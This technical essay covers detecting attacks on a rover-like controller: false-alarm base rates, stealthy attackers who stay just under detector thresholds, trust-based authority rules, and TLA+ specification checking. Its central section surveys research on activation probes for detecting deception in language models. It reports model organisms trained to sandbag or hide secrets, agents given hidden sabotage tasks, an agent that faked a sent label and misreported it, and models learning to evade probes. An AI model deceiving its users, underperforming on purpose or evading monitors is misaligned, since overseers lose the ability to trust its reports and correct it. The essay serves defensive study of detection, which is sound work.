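One false alarm in 10,000 hours may look like an absurdly strict target. It follows from how rare attacks are. Suppose an attack is under way in one hour out of 10,000, and that a detector raises an alarm in 99% of attacked hours and 1% of honest ones. Over 10,000 hours:

- The one attacked hour produces 0.99 alarms on average.
- The 9,999 honest hours produce about 100 alarms.

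If about one hour in 10,000 contains false sensor data, and a detector is right 99% of the time both in those hours and in normal ones, only about 1% of its alarms are real. Raising the detection rate to 100% hardly changes this. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate has to fall a hundredfold, to about one in 10,000 hours.

Published test results rarely make this visible, because the test sets contain so many attacks. *Ti-iLSTM* (2026) reports a small neural network that looks for anomalies in SWaT data:

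| | Network raised an alarm | Network raised no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous sequences | 13,387 | 108 |
| Normal sequences | 342 | 16,154 |

The network detects 99.2% of anomalies, and 97.5% of its alarms are real. The second figure depends on how common anomalies are, and 45% of the test sequences are anomalous. If one sequence in 10,000 were anomalous and the error rates stayed the same, only about 0.5% of the alarms would be real.

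The share of alarms that are real limits how drastic the response to an alarm should be. If 1% are real, reacting is worthwhile only if ignoring a real attack does at least about 100 times as much harm as reacting to a false alarm. Pausing the rover for a few seconds to take more readings easily meets that condition, as does switching to a second sensor, but abandoning the mission may not. An engineer can also grade the response, so that a first alarm slows the rover and only a persistent one stops it or calls a person. Anyone who can falsify a sensor can also set off the alarm deliberately, so if every alarm stops the rover, an adversary can use the detector to stop it.

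The one-in-10,000 figure is an assumption, and it is unreliable when an adversary chooses the timing. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues prefer to report the expected time between false alarms, which an engineer can measure without guessing how often attacks happen. This measure is also easier for operators to use, because they can understand "one false alarm every three hours" immediately, but to interpret a rate of 0.1% they need to know how often the detector makes a decision.

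### An attacker who knows the threshold

Urbina and colleagues ran experiments in 2016 on a room-sized plant that purifies water in six stages. In one stage, a pump adds acid when the pH rises above 7.05 and stops when it falls below 6.95. They added a network device that could change messages between the controller and the equipment. In the first attack, the device reported a high pH so that the pump kept running and the water turned dangerously acidic. A single-reading test and a test with memory both detected this. In the second, the pump kept running despite commands to stop and reported that it had stopped. Only the test with memory detected this attack. It also detected several random attacks, giving it a 100% detection rate in these experiments.

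They then repeated the exercise with an attacker who knows the model, the test and the threshold, and keeps the test statistic just below the threshold. The linear model that had looked good no longer stopped the attacker from driving the pH below 5, where acid damages the plant's membranes and pipes. The attacker needed less than 3 minutes to do this against a more elaborate linear model, and more than 5 minutes against the best nonlinear one. Given enough time, the attacker succeeded against every detector they tried.

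This attacker adjusts to each detector and its threshold, so every detector has a detection rate of zero and the rate cannot be used to rank them. Urbina and colleagues propose measuring how far an undetected attacker can push a safety-relevant quantity per unit of time, and plotting this against the expected time between false alarms. One detector is better than another if it allows less damage at the same false alarm rate.

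Suppose the rover is still parked but its distance is no longer known, so it keeps an estimate and corrects it after each reading by one fifth of the residual. If an adversary adds a constant 10 cm to the readings, the average residuals start at 1, then fall to 0.8, 0.64 and lower as the estimate moves toward the false readings. CUSUM subtracts an allowance of 0.5 from each residual, so it rises by less than 1 in total, far below its threshold of 9.3. Once the estimate includes the error, the residuals look normal again.

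To do more harm the adversary has to keep pushing. Take the worst case, in which the adversary can replace every reading and so controls each residual exactly. With both detectors set to one false alarm an hour:

| Test | Largest residual the adversary can sustain | Error added to the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Single reading, threshold 4.19 | 4.19 standard deviations | 84 cm per second |
| CUSUM, threshold 9.3 | 0.5 standard deviations | 10 cm per second, after an initial jump of up to 20 cm |

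Neither test raises an alarm, but a safety margin of 1 metre lasts 1.2 seconds with the first and 8 seconds with the second. Eight seconds may be long enough for another safeguard to intervene, such as a bumper switch or a rule that limits how long the rover may move while relying on one sensor.

Murguia and Ruths derive a general version for plants in which estimation errors die out by themselves. In such plants, the error an undetected attacker can cause is bounded, and the bound for the chi-squared test is √(α/b) times the bound for CUSUM, where α is the chi-squared threshold and b is the CUSUM allowance. For two measurements and false alarm rates between 1% and 10% per reading, the formula gives a ratio between 1.5 and 2.1. They write "at least two times", which holds only near the 1% rate. In the reactor simulation, with a larger allowance, the ratio was 1.28. CUSUM's advantage in these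 cases is smaller than on the rover, partly because the false alarm rates are so loose. A rate of 1% per reading would mean 360 false alarms an hour on the rover. If estimation errors do not die out, as in the parked rover, neither test bounds the eventual damage.

Another advantage of CUSUM is that an attacker must know the current value of the running total to use the threshold fully. This total depends on the whole history of readings and is not sent over the network. Murguia and Ruths assume the attacker knows it anyway, to analyze the worst case.

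### What tests on plants and vehicles have found

The water tank in Urbina and colleagues' plant gives the clearest comparison of the single-reading test and CUSUM on physical equipment. The controller closes the inlet when the level reaches 0.8 m, and the tank overflows at 1.1 m, so an attacker has to hide an error of 0.3 m to make it overflow. The detector predicts the next level with a mass balance, adding the net inflow divided by the tank's area to the current level. The researchers ran 20 undetected attacks, averaging 40 minutes each, in which the reported level rose more slowly than the real one. With the single-reading test, the attacker could spill a large amount of water unless the threshold was so low that false alarms became frequent. With CUSUM, a threshold that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes prevented the spill.

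The result is useful, but the 170-minute average between false alarms comes from 8 hours of attack-free operation, which would contain about three false alarms. Three events are compatible with a true average of about one to 13 hours. The paper rates testbeds as only partly suitable for measuring false alarms and considers data from working plants better. The researchers prefer simulation for measuring the damage an attack can do, because no real pumps are at risk. They could not test hidden attacks on the tank's pumps, since switching the pumps fast enough to avoid detection would have broken them. Their survey of earlier work found no proposal validated on a testbed, on working-plant data and in simulation, and most of the proposals used single-reading tests.

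Test results depend just as much on the choice of attacks in recent work on vehicles. In *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434*, ud din and Ahmed (2026) simulated a lane-keeping test in which a car under a stealthy attack left its lane while seven monitors each raised alarms on fewer than 2.4% of samples, whereas conventional attacks triggered alarms on 66% to 100%.

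A detector can also flag fewer attacks than its false alarm rate alone would predict. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) simulates drones whose satellite positions all drift together at 5 to 20 cm per second. Because the drones share the same error, their positions relative to one another look right. One test, set to a 5% false alarm rate, flagged 1 of 60 attacked runs, fewer than the 3 expected from false alarms alone. A detector that compared the swarm with trusted reference points at known absolute positions flagged the attack throughout. It succeeded because it used different information, and no change of threshold would have made the first test work.

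Attacks on working systems give another reason to score damage as well as detection. Urbina and colleagues cite Stuxnet, malware that sabotaged centrifuges by altering their rotation speed, as one of the cases that motivate their work. Sayin and Başar (2018), in *Secure Sensor Design Against Undetected Infiltration*, note that in 2010 it substantially damaged control systems that were supposed to be isolated from outside networks. They also cite Dragonfly, malware that operated for a long time undetected in control systems in the energy and pharmaceutical industries. They therefore design for the period before detection. In their model an attacker may already have taken over the controller, so they choose what the sensors disclose to it to limit the harm without much effect on normal operation. The design is theoretical, applies to linear systems, and addresses an infiltrated controller rather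 than false readings, but it minimises harm, which a detection rate does not measure.

### When trust declines slowly

Instead of raising a single alarm, a controller can keep a trust score and adjust its authority as the score changes, which seems gentler than an emergency stop. However, the rule that turns scores into authority can miss a slow drift, just as a single-reading test can. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) reports that in drones, residual detectors respond well to a sudden offset but raise no alarm for a long time during a slow drift.

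Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, tested a rule designed to withdraw authority quickly and restore it cautiously. The rule combines trust, stability and risk into one readiness score, which it maps to six levels of authority, from 0 to 5. If the score drops by more than 0.10 in one interval, the rule immediately lowers authority to the level the new score supports. It raises authority by one level only after three consecutive scores clearly above the current band. In all other cases, authority stays the same.

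Suppose the score falls from 0.52, which supports level 3, to 0.22, which supports level 1. If it falls in one interval, the controller drops to level 1 at once. If it falls by 0.03 in each of ten intervals, no single drop exceeds 0.10, and the controller still has level 3 authority at the end.

The researchers measured this on 100 simulated traces in which conditions deteriorate for 20 intervals. They kept the size of the decline the same and varied only how many intervals it took. The symmetric comparison rule requires three consecutive scores outside the current band, plus a margin, to move authority in either direction. The table shows the average number of intervals, out of 20, in which authority was higher than the score supported.

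| Rule | Sudden drop | Over 5 intervals | Over 10 intervals | Over 20 intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast to withdraw, slow to restore | 0.8 | 18.9 | 18.2 | 15.9 |
| Symmetric | 9.8 | 10.1 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| Authority never changes | 19.9 | 19.1 | 17.9 | 15.4 |

After a sudden drop, the fast rule did much better than the others. In a gradual decline, it did about as badly as never changing authority. When the decline lasted 10 or 20 intervals, it did slightly worse than that, because on a few traces it had raised authority before the decline began. The number for the longest decline is smaller because the score took longer to fall below the level already granted, not because the rule worked better.

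Shihab and colleagues added this experiment after completing their main study, and they call it exploratory. The scores are synthetic, no real agent was involved, and the authority levels carry no actual permissions. But the failure depends little on how realistic the traces are, because the rule lowers authority only after a sharp drop in the score. An adversary who controls the pace of a deception would naturally choose a slow one. Shihab and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, combining the two triggers, so that authority falls at once after a sharp drop and also whenever the score stays below the level required for the current authority.

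## Testing whether a neural network's activations reveal its own deception

A deceiving controller's internal state contains evidence that its report lacks. If the rover's learned planner represents the distance to the obstacle as 1 but reports 2, its internal state differs from that of an honest planner at distance 2. The two-histories argument therefore doesn't rule out a detector that reads the internal state.

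Deception is harder to read from a language model's activations. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers computes thousands of unlabeled activations for every token. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that something consistent has to happen inside the model whenever it deceives, because otherwise there would be no reason to expect a detector fitted to some deceptions to work on others. In the easiest case, one feature is active in every lie. At the other extreme, they imagine a model that is just a huge table of stored responses. Some of the responses might be deceptive by any outside standard, but nothing in the table's structure would mark them.

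Their more realistic hard case comes from chess. A program that searches through possible moves may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line for another, without having any internal representation of "discovered attack". The search finds each one afresh. Deception in a neural network could likewise be a pattern in behaviour with no common internal cause. Only experiments can settle whether it is, and the experiments below all use language models.

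### How a probe is built

Before 2025, most probes (classifiers trained on activations) learned to separate true statements from false ones, and some learned less than they seemed to. Levinstein and Herrmann found that one such probe failed on negated versions of the statements in its own training set. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on the intention to deceive instead. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, build on that method, which works as follows:

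1. Take a simple fact, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal. Insert it as the model's response twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The two instructions are called an instruction pair.
2. Discard the last five tokens, so that the response breaks off at "The blue whale is the". The probe then can't succeed by noticing whether the statement is true.
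3. Record the activations at one layer for the remaining tokens. Natarajan and colleagues mostly used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google.
4. Fit a logistic regression. This finds a weight for each activation and a constant b so that p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)) is close to 1 for deceptive examples and close to 0 for honest ones, where h is the list of activations and w the list of weights.
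5. Score a set of ordinary honest responses and set the threshold at the value that only 1% of them exceed.

With two activations, 1.5 and 0.5, weights of 2 and −1, and b = −1, the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and p is 0.82. If the alarm threshold is 0.9 because 1% of honest responses score above it, this response raises no alarm.

A probe's measured detection rate can depend heavily on how its threshold is set. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute rebuilt the 2025 probe. They could reproduce its published performance only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code, which set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of whole responses. Correcting the threshold reduced the share of deceptive responses the probe detected in a role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%.

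### The labelling problem

To test a probe, researchers need responses they can confidently label honest or deceptive. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack such responses for strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to achieve some outcome. Whether a false statement counts as strategic deception depends on what the model believes and is trying to do, and other explanations for the statement often fit just as well.

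A false statement may simply be an error. A model whose training data ends in March may be wrong about April without representing anything as false. A falsehood can also be a reflex. Smith and colleagues contrast an opossum playing dead with a poker player who bluffs to influence what an opponent believes. A model fine-tuned (given extra training on a narrow task) to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice is probably more like the opossum. Testing this requires further experiments, such as changing what the user seems to believe and checking whether the model's behaviour changes too.

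Role-play is a common way to get a model to say false things, but it can leave unclear whether the model is deceiving or acting. One prompt in MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, casts the model as an agent guarding secret documents under the White House who is questioned by the President about a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the false assurance, but wrote it as a scene from a novel, describing the agent's posture and steady voice. When Smith and colleagues asked the same model who had probably written prompts like this, it very often named an AI safety researcher. It rarely gave that answer for prompts from real users. A model that is only acting a part deceives nobody, so a detector of deceptive intent might be correct not to flag its false statements.

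Instructions can also make it hard to tell whether a model is being deceptive. In one test, a user claims to be making a weapon and asks a multiple-choice question, demanding a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then told the user that it was deliberately obstructing the project. That looks more like a compromise between refusing and following the format than an attempt to trick anyone. Prompts can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to make it drop the claim, whereas one sentence telling it to stop role-playing almost always ended a MASK persona. If Gemini had really come to believe that it was Qwen, the claim was honest, and a test that labels it a lie would penalise a detector for correctly classifying it as honest.

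Many researchers therefore aim at the easier target of detecting lies, meaning statements the model believes to be false, whatever their purpose. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) observes that several probes presented as deception detectors in effect learn from lies. Targeting lies avoids the question of intent but still requires evidence of what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues point out that this requirement is circular, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore only build tests from lies that some method can detect.

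The choice of stand-in greatly affects the results. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports tests of lie detectors on models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The measure is AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random deceptive case above a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was between 0.90 and 1.00 when an added instruction had told the model to deceive, but only between 0.53 and 0.72 when the model deceived without one.

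### Probes that fail on other kinds of lie

Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench in 2025 to test detectors on a wider range of lies. Open-weight models generate the lies, which vary in subject and in the model's reason for lying. According to Cooney and colleagues, existing detectors, including probes of the kind described above, scored near chance in many of its settings.

To find out which part of a probe's design was responsible for differences in AUC, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, training facts, tokens and layer. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in AUC, the layer 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model from Meta, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

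Natarajan and colleagues then tested probes on ten datasets, some of them from Liars' Bench and MASK. The standard instruction pair gave an average AUC of 0.689. The best single alternative, chosen on separate data, gave 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results gave 0.797, partly by luck, because there were 23 candidates per dataset. They conclude that developers should match probes to the deception they expect. Their experiments on synthetic data suggest that developers can do this in advance if they know the type. This helps a developer worried about one specific behaviour, but developers may not know which type of deception a controller has learned.

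A probe trained and tested on the same dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations nearly always contained something that separated the lies from the honest answers in that dataset. Some of what separated them may have had little to do with lying, since a probe can use any difference between the two groups.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found the same gap with more varied probes. They tested Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model, on four settings from Liars' Bench, reading activations one-fifth and two-thirds of the way through its layers. The table compares a logistic regression trained on other data with a probe trained on half of each test set and tested on the other half. The second probe reads activations after a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive.

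| What the model lies about | Trained elsewhere, early layer | Trained elsewhere, later layer | Trained on the same setting, early / later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own identity, on instruction | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Knowing the user's gender, after fine-tuning | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 / 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94 / 0.95 |

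An AUC of 0.13 means that a lie scored below an honest answer 87% of the time, so reversing the probe's output would have made it fairly good. But the same reversal would make it fail on lies about identity, and knowing whether to reverse it requires labelled examples of the kind of lie in question. Labelling errors may also limit the result in the third row. In the same setting for Llama 3.3 70B, an automated check by Cooney and colleagues contradicted 34% of the "lie" labels and 13% of the "honest" ones.

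*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) offers an explanation for scores this far below chance. Truth probes fitted only to contexts in which the model complied scored near zero when it deceived, while probes fitted to a mixture of compliant and deceptive contexts reached 1.000. Similarly, if a probe meant to read the rover's distance is trained only on honest examples, the distance the rover represents always equals the distance it reports, and the probe might learn either. When the rover later represents 1 and reports 2, a probe that learned the reported distance gives the wrong answer every time, even though the activations contain the right one.

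Cooney and colleagues tested whether probes work on models trained to lie. They built 13 model organisms, which are models deliberately given a bad behaviour so that researchers can study it. Each had a secret, such as underperforming at maths in English, fabricating citations about AI safety, or assuming that the user was a woman. The models discussed their secrets in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, but denied them when asked. This reasoning is the main evidence that they believed the opposite of what they told the user.

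Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, detectors were generally better at catching instructed lies in more capable models. The AUC of the 2025 probe fell from 0.91 on instructed lies to 0.75 on the trained organisms. Cooney and colleagues' new probe, which reads the activations as the model answers "did you lie?", had an AUC of 0.87 on instructed lies and 0.75 on the organisms. A separate language model that read the chain of thought did best, but the comparison favours it because the researchers had selected organisms whose written reasoning revealed the secret.

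### A larger and more varied training set

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026) reports much better results. The researchers assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of examples, half of them containing a knowing falsehood. In almost all of those, the falsehood contradicts something earlier in the transcript or a well-known fact, so the label doesn't depend on which model is probed. About three-quarters of the transcripts come from existing datasets, with a follow-up question added, such as "Did you answer accurately?". The researchers trained four types of probe, from averaged logistic regressions to a small transformer that reads six layers and many tokens together. They inserted "Yes" and then "No" as the answer to the follow-up question, instead of waiting for the model to answer, and subtracted one probe score from the other. This removes whatever the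 context adds to both scores.

The researchers first tested the probes as monitors of agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks. In two test environments, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, they gave some agents a hidden side task that the user hadn't requested. The best probes had AUCs of 0.987 and 0.980, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read only the agent's actions, which cost far more to run. The probes' lead was bigger when false alarms were limited to 1% of honest steps. At that limit, the best probe for Qwen3.5-397B flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after the side task began than a monitor using Kimi K3, another large language model.

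These agents were told to pursue the side task, so the result is about instructed sabotage. The tests of hidden beliefs are closer to the case of a deceiving controller. Chinese models often give false answers to politically sensitive questions, and the probes separated those from truthful answers with an AUC of at least 0.98 on every model but the smallest. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested the probes on eight model organisms, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of them, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two with a secret belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 on the one that deliberately underperforms at maths.

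Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the sandbagger's low score may be correct, because when asked, the model might not believe that it sandbags. When they put an example of its sandbagging in the transcript, the AUC rose to 0.93. Their explanation is reasonable, but the higher AUC doesn't establish it. With the example present, the model's denial contradicts something earlier in the transcript, and the probes learned from that kind of falsehood. Cooney and colleagues also found that the sandbaggers reasoned about underperforming on 94% of unfamiliar maths questions, so the belief seems to be active when the model does maths, if not when it talks about itself. If a low score always meant that the model held no belief, no result could count against the probe.

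The eighth organism shows that a belief can depend heavily on context. It steers paying business customers towards a fictional cloud provider but behaves normally with free users. On its denials to business customers, the probe achieved an AUC of 0.997 and caught 94% of them, with false alarms on 2% of honest denials. At the same false alarm rate, it caught 2% of denials to free users, which is no better than chance. An auditor who tested only the free version would have found nothing, even though the same network served both groups.

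### Why the results conflict

The two groups got different results on largely the same organisms. Cooney and colleagues found little usable signal, while the transformer probe in *Telling FIBS* had a median AUC of 0.908 across its eight organisms. Several differences between the experiments could explain this.

Training data probably explains much of the difference. Cooney and colleagues used probes trained on short factual statements or questions about which country a city is in, whereas the newer probes were trained on 28 families of falsehood. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that their SHADE-Arena results kept improving as they increased the training set from about 3,000 examples to 153,000. Natarajan and colleagues gained a lot by changing the instruction pair and almost nothing by changing the facts, so varying the contrast between honesty and deception seems to matter more than varying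 the subject matter.

Probe design seems to matter less. The four probe types in *Telling FIBS* had SHADE-Arena AUCs within 0.05 of each other on the larger models except Kimi K3. On that model, the averaged logistic regressions reached 0.89 and the two best designs reached 0.98. Moustafa and colleagues tried a probe that also uses products of pairs of activations, and its average AUC was 0.42, compared with 0.47 for logistic regression.

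However, neither data nor design explains the result of one baseline. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each organism "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a falsehood. This method needs no training examples, and its median AUC was 0.913, slightly higher than the probe's. So at least on these organisms, much of the improvement may come from how the question is asked. The choice of test cases could also contribute. The researchers kept only lies that a chain-of-thought monitor had flagged and honest denials that it had not, which removes doubtful cases and makes the labels more reliable but can also make the test easier.

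A probe's performance still depends on the type of lie. Cooney and colleagues showed this most directly by giving an ordinary model the secret about the user's gender in its instructions, with no fine-tuning. The 2025 probe was still near chance at its threshold, so it couldn't detect this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. Their own probe did well on the instructed model and worse on the fine-tuned one, which suggests that fine-tuning caused the decline. Researchers have also found that models can learn to evade probes, so a good score on a model under no pressure to evade them is weak evidence that a probe will work on a model under such pressure.

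### From a high AUC to a usable alarm

An AUC summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds, but an alarm uses only one, usually a strict one. Suppose there are 100 honest runs and 10 deceptive ones, and every deceptive run scores above 98 of the honest runs and below the other two. The AUC is 0.98, but a threshold that allows only one false alarm must be at least as high as the second-highest honest score, so it catches none of the deceptive runs.

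*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) comes close to this in practice. It tested nine models on 477 versions of everyday tasks in simulated applications such as email and shopping, with pressures such as corrupted files, query limits or messages claiming authority. In one version, an agent that couldn't forward a return label wrote its own text file under the original filename, emailed that, and told the user that it had sent the printable label. A language model compared each agent's report with the record of what the agent had seen and done. Of the runs with a clear verdict, it judged 24.8% deceptive for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.7% for GPT-6 Astra and none of 472 for Claude Opus 5.

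The probe for explicit false claims had an AUC of 0.979 on runs by Gemini models. The table shows how many deceptive runs it caught at three thresholds and gives results for a combined detector that also looked for concealment and evasive wording.

| False alarms per neutral turn | False claims caught, of 37 runs | Any deception caught, of 39 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 7 |
| 2% | 21 | 14 |
| 5% | 37 | 29 |

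At the strictest threshold, the probe missed 30 of 37 deceptive runs. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be from about 10% to 34%, but even 34% is low for an AUC of 0.979. The false alarm rate is per turn, and runs in the benchmark average 16 turns, so an honest run has many chances to trigger a false alarm.

AgentDecept provides weaker evidence on whether a model's own activations reveal deception, because Zhang and colleagues replayed the transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations instead. Those activations can reflect a contradiction between an agent's report and the visible record, but they can't contain anything that only Gemini represented. The labels also record whether a report was misleading, regardless of what the agent believed. The probe is therefore closer to a low-compute transcript classifier than to a lie detector, and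 it couldn't detect a secret that left no trace in the text.

Thresholds can also fail when a probe moves to new data. On the trained organisms, the 2025 probe had an AUC of 0.75, but its balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of lies and honest answers it classified correctly, was only 0.52. If the false alarm rate had stayed at the intended 1%, the probe would have caught about 5% of lies. Cooney and colleagues had set the threshold on ordinary chat responses, which may score differently from answers about secret goals. *Telling FIBS* set the 1% threshold for its agent tests using the honest steps in those same tests. A developer can't reuse that threshold in a new deployment, and would need to set one using honest data from the tasks the controller will perform.

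If deception is rare, even a 1% false alarm rate makes most alarms false. The same is true when detecting false sensor data. Hollinsworth and colleagues still recommend probes for monitoring risky models, but warn that false positives may be a problem in realistic use. Their recommendation seems right if an alarm leads to a closer look, such as a second monitor or a person reading the transcript. Cooney and colleagues consider claims such as "this model does not believe it has a hidden goal", at 95% confidence, well out of reach of current methods. The absence of an alarm is therefore a poor reason to give a controller more authority, and permission checks that ignore the model's internal state avoid relying on a probe in this way.

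## Specifying authority logic in TLA+ and checking it

Authority logic usually has few enough cases for a program to try all of them, if someone writes the rules in an unambiguous language. Leslie Lamport designed one such language, TLA+, in the 1990s. His book *Specifying Systems* (2002) explains TLA+ and TLC, a program that searches a specification's reachable states for violations of a stated property.

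### Reading a specification

A TLA+ specification declares variables and defines which values they may start with and how they may change. A state assigns each variable a value. A step is a pair of successive states, and a behaviour is an infinite sequence of states. The rover's specification has three variables: the true distance d, the latest reading r, and the latest action a, which is MOVE or HOLD.

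```
---- MODULE Rover ----
EXTENDS Integers
VARIABLES d, r, a
vars == <<d, r, a>>

Init == d = 3 /\ r = 3 /\ a = "HOLD"

Next == /\ r' = d
        /\ a' = IF r' >= 2 THEN "MOVE" ELSE "HOLD"
        /\ d' = IF a' = "MOVE" THEN d - 1 ELSE d

Spec == Init /\ [][Next]_vars

MoveRule  == a = "MOVE" => r >= 2
Clearance == d >= 1
====
```

The symbol == gives a formula a name, /\ means "and", and => means "implies". A prime marks a variable's value after the step, so r' = d requires the new reading to equal the distance before the rover moves. A formula like Next is a condition on a pair of states, and Lamport warns against thinking of it as something a computer executes.

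Only the line for a' is authority logic. The line for r' assumes that readings are true, and the line for d' assumes that a move covers exactly one unit and that nothing else changes the distance. The module therefore contains both the specification S and the environment assumptions W. An engineer can add an adversary to the model by changing the line for r'.

Spec requires Init to hold at the start and uses [], which means "always", to require that every step satisfy [Next]_vars. A step does so if it satisfies Next or leaves all three variables unchanged. Lamport explains the need for idle steps with an hour clock in a weather station. The temperature display can change while the hour stays the same, so a specification that made the hour advance at every step would rule out a working clock.

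The module makes the rover read, decide and move in a single step, so nothing can happen between the reading and the move. If the obstacle could roll one unit closer in that interval, a rover that had just read 2 would hit it, and this module could not reveal the problem. Lamport makes a similar simplification in an example where two voltages change at the same instant. He points out that his specification doesn't show that one voltage has to settle before the other changes. He considers choosing what to leave out the hardest part of writing a specification.

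### Four states and two invariants

An invariant is a condition that holds in every reachable state. MoveRule requires a reading of at least 2 whenever the last action was a move. Clearance is the rover's requirement R, that the distance never falls below 1. The table lists the states that TLC reaches, in the form (d, r, a), under the correct guard and under a deliberately broken one. After a move, r is one more than d because the rover took the reading before it moved.

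| State | Correct guard, r' ≥ 2 | Broken guard, r' ≥ 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 3, HOLD) | (3, 3, HOLD) |
| 2 | (2, 3, MOVE) | (2, 3, MOVE) |
| 3 | (1, 2, MOVE) | (1, 2, MOVE) |
| 4 | (1, 1, HOLD) | (0, 1, MOVE) |

With the correct guard, state 4 leads only back to itself, so the search is complete. Both invariants hold in all four states. With the broken guard, the rover moves on a reading of 1 and reaches distance 0, which violates both invariants. TLC stops there and prints the four states in the right-hand column as a counterexample.

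A missing prime causes the same failure. If the guard is r >= 2 instead of r' >= 2, the rover acts on the reading from the previous cycle, and TLC prints the same four states. A counterexample shows what goes wrong, but the engineer still has to find the faulty line.

MoveRule repeats the guard almost word for word, so it catches slips but not errors of judgement. An engineer who thinks it is safe to move at a reading of 1 will write 1 in both places, and MoveRule will pass. Clearance will still fail, because it checks the distance rather than the rule.

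### Checks that cannot fail

Suppose the engineer writes MoveRule as a = "Move" => r >= 2. TLA+ has no types and any two strings are comparable, so TLC accepts this. But a never equals "Move", so the condition holds in every state, including (0, 1, MOVE). TLC would therefore report no violation of this MoveRule whether the guard was right or wrong.

A guard of r' >= 20 causes a different problem. The rover never moves, so its only reachable state is the starting one. Both invariants hold, but the rover is useless, and the only hint of this in TLC's output is a suspiciously small number of states.

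One can catch a mistake like the misspelt invariant by breaking the specification on purpose and confirming that TLC reports an error. With the guard r' >= 1, MoveRule should fail, and if it passes, the check is faulty. For properties that involve "eventually", Lamport similarly advises having TLC check one that the specification does not satisfy, to make sure it reports an error. TLC can also count how often it used each part of Next. A count of zero may mean that the specification contains a mistake, or that the model is too small to exercise that part.

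OpenClaw's *Formal verification (security models)* describes how the open-source AI agent's security claims are checked. Each claim has its own TLC check, and many also have a "negative model", a version of the model with a realistic bug added deliberately, for which TLC should produce a counterexample. Moltbot's *Formal Verification (Security Models)*, the same page under the project's earlier name, cautions that the checks do not prove the full implementation correct.

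Such tests are especially useful when a language model drafts the specification, because a draft can pass its checks without specifying what the engineer intended. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (March 2026) evaluates 30 language models on 205 specifications, and the highest semantic correctness any model achieved was 8.6%. Newer models may well do better, but testing a draft by breaking its guards takes an engineer only a few minutes, whoever wrote it.

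### Properties about progress

MoveRule and Clearance are safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. An example for the rover is <>(d = 1), where <> means "eventually". The module above does not satisfy it, because Spec allows the rover to take idle steps forever and stay at distance 3.

Fairness conditions rule out this kind of idling. Merz (2019) distinguishes two of them in *Formal specification and verification*. Under weak fairness, a step that stays possible must eventually happen. Under strong fairness, a step that keeps becoming possible must eventually happen, even if it doesn't stay possible. Suppose the rover may move only while a radio link is up, and the link keeps dropping. Weak fairness would let the rover stay still forever, but strong fairness would require it to move eventually.

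The rover in the module has no radio link, so weak fairness is enough. If WF_vars(Next) is added to Spec, the rover must eventually reach distance 1. A rover with the guard r' >= 20 fails this check, so checking a liveness property can reveal a specification that is safe only because it does nothing.

The property that control eventually passes to a person sets no deadline, so a controller that hands over a year after losing its sensors still satisfies it.

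### How TLC searches

TLC puts the initial states in a queue. It then repeatedly takes the first state from the queue, computes every state that could follow it, and checks the invariants in each. New states go to the back of the queue. The search ends when the queue is empty or a check fails. Because TLC explores all states one step away before any that are two steps away, any counterexample it finds is as short as possible.

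For the rover, TLC generates five states: the initial state and one successor of each of the four reachable states. Four of the five are distinct. The two counts can differ a lot in larger specifications. Lamport's sample output has 2,846 generated states, of which 984 are distinct.

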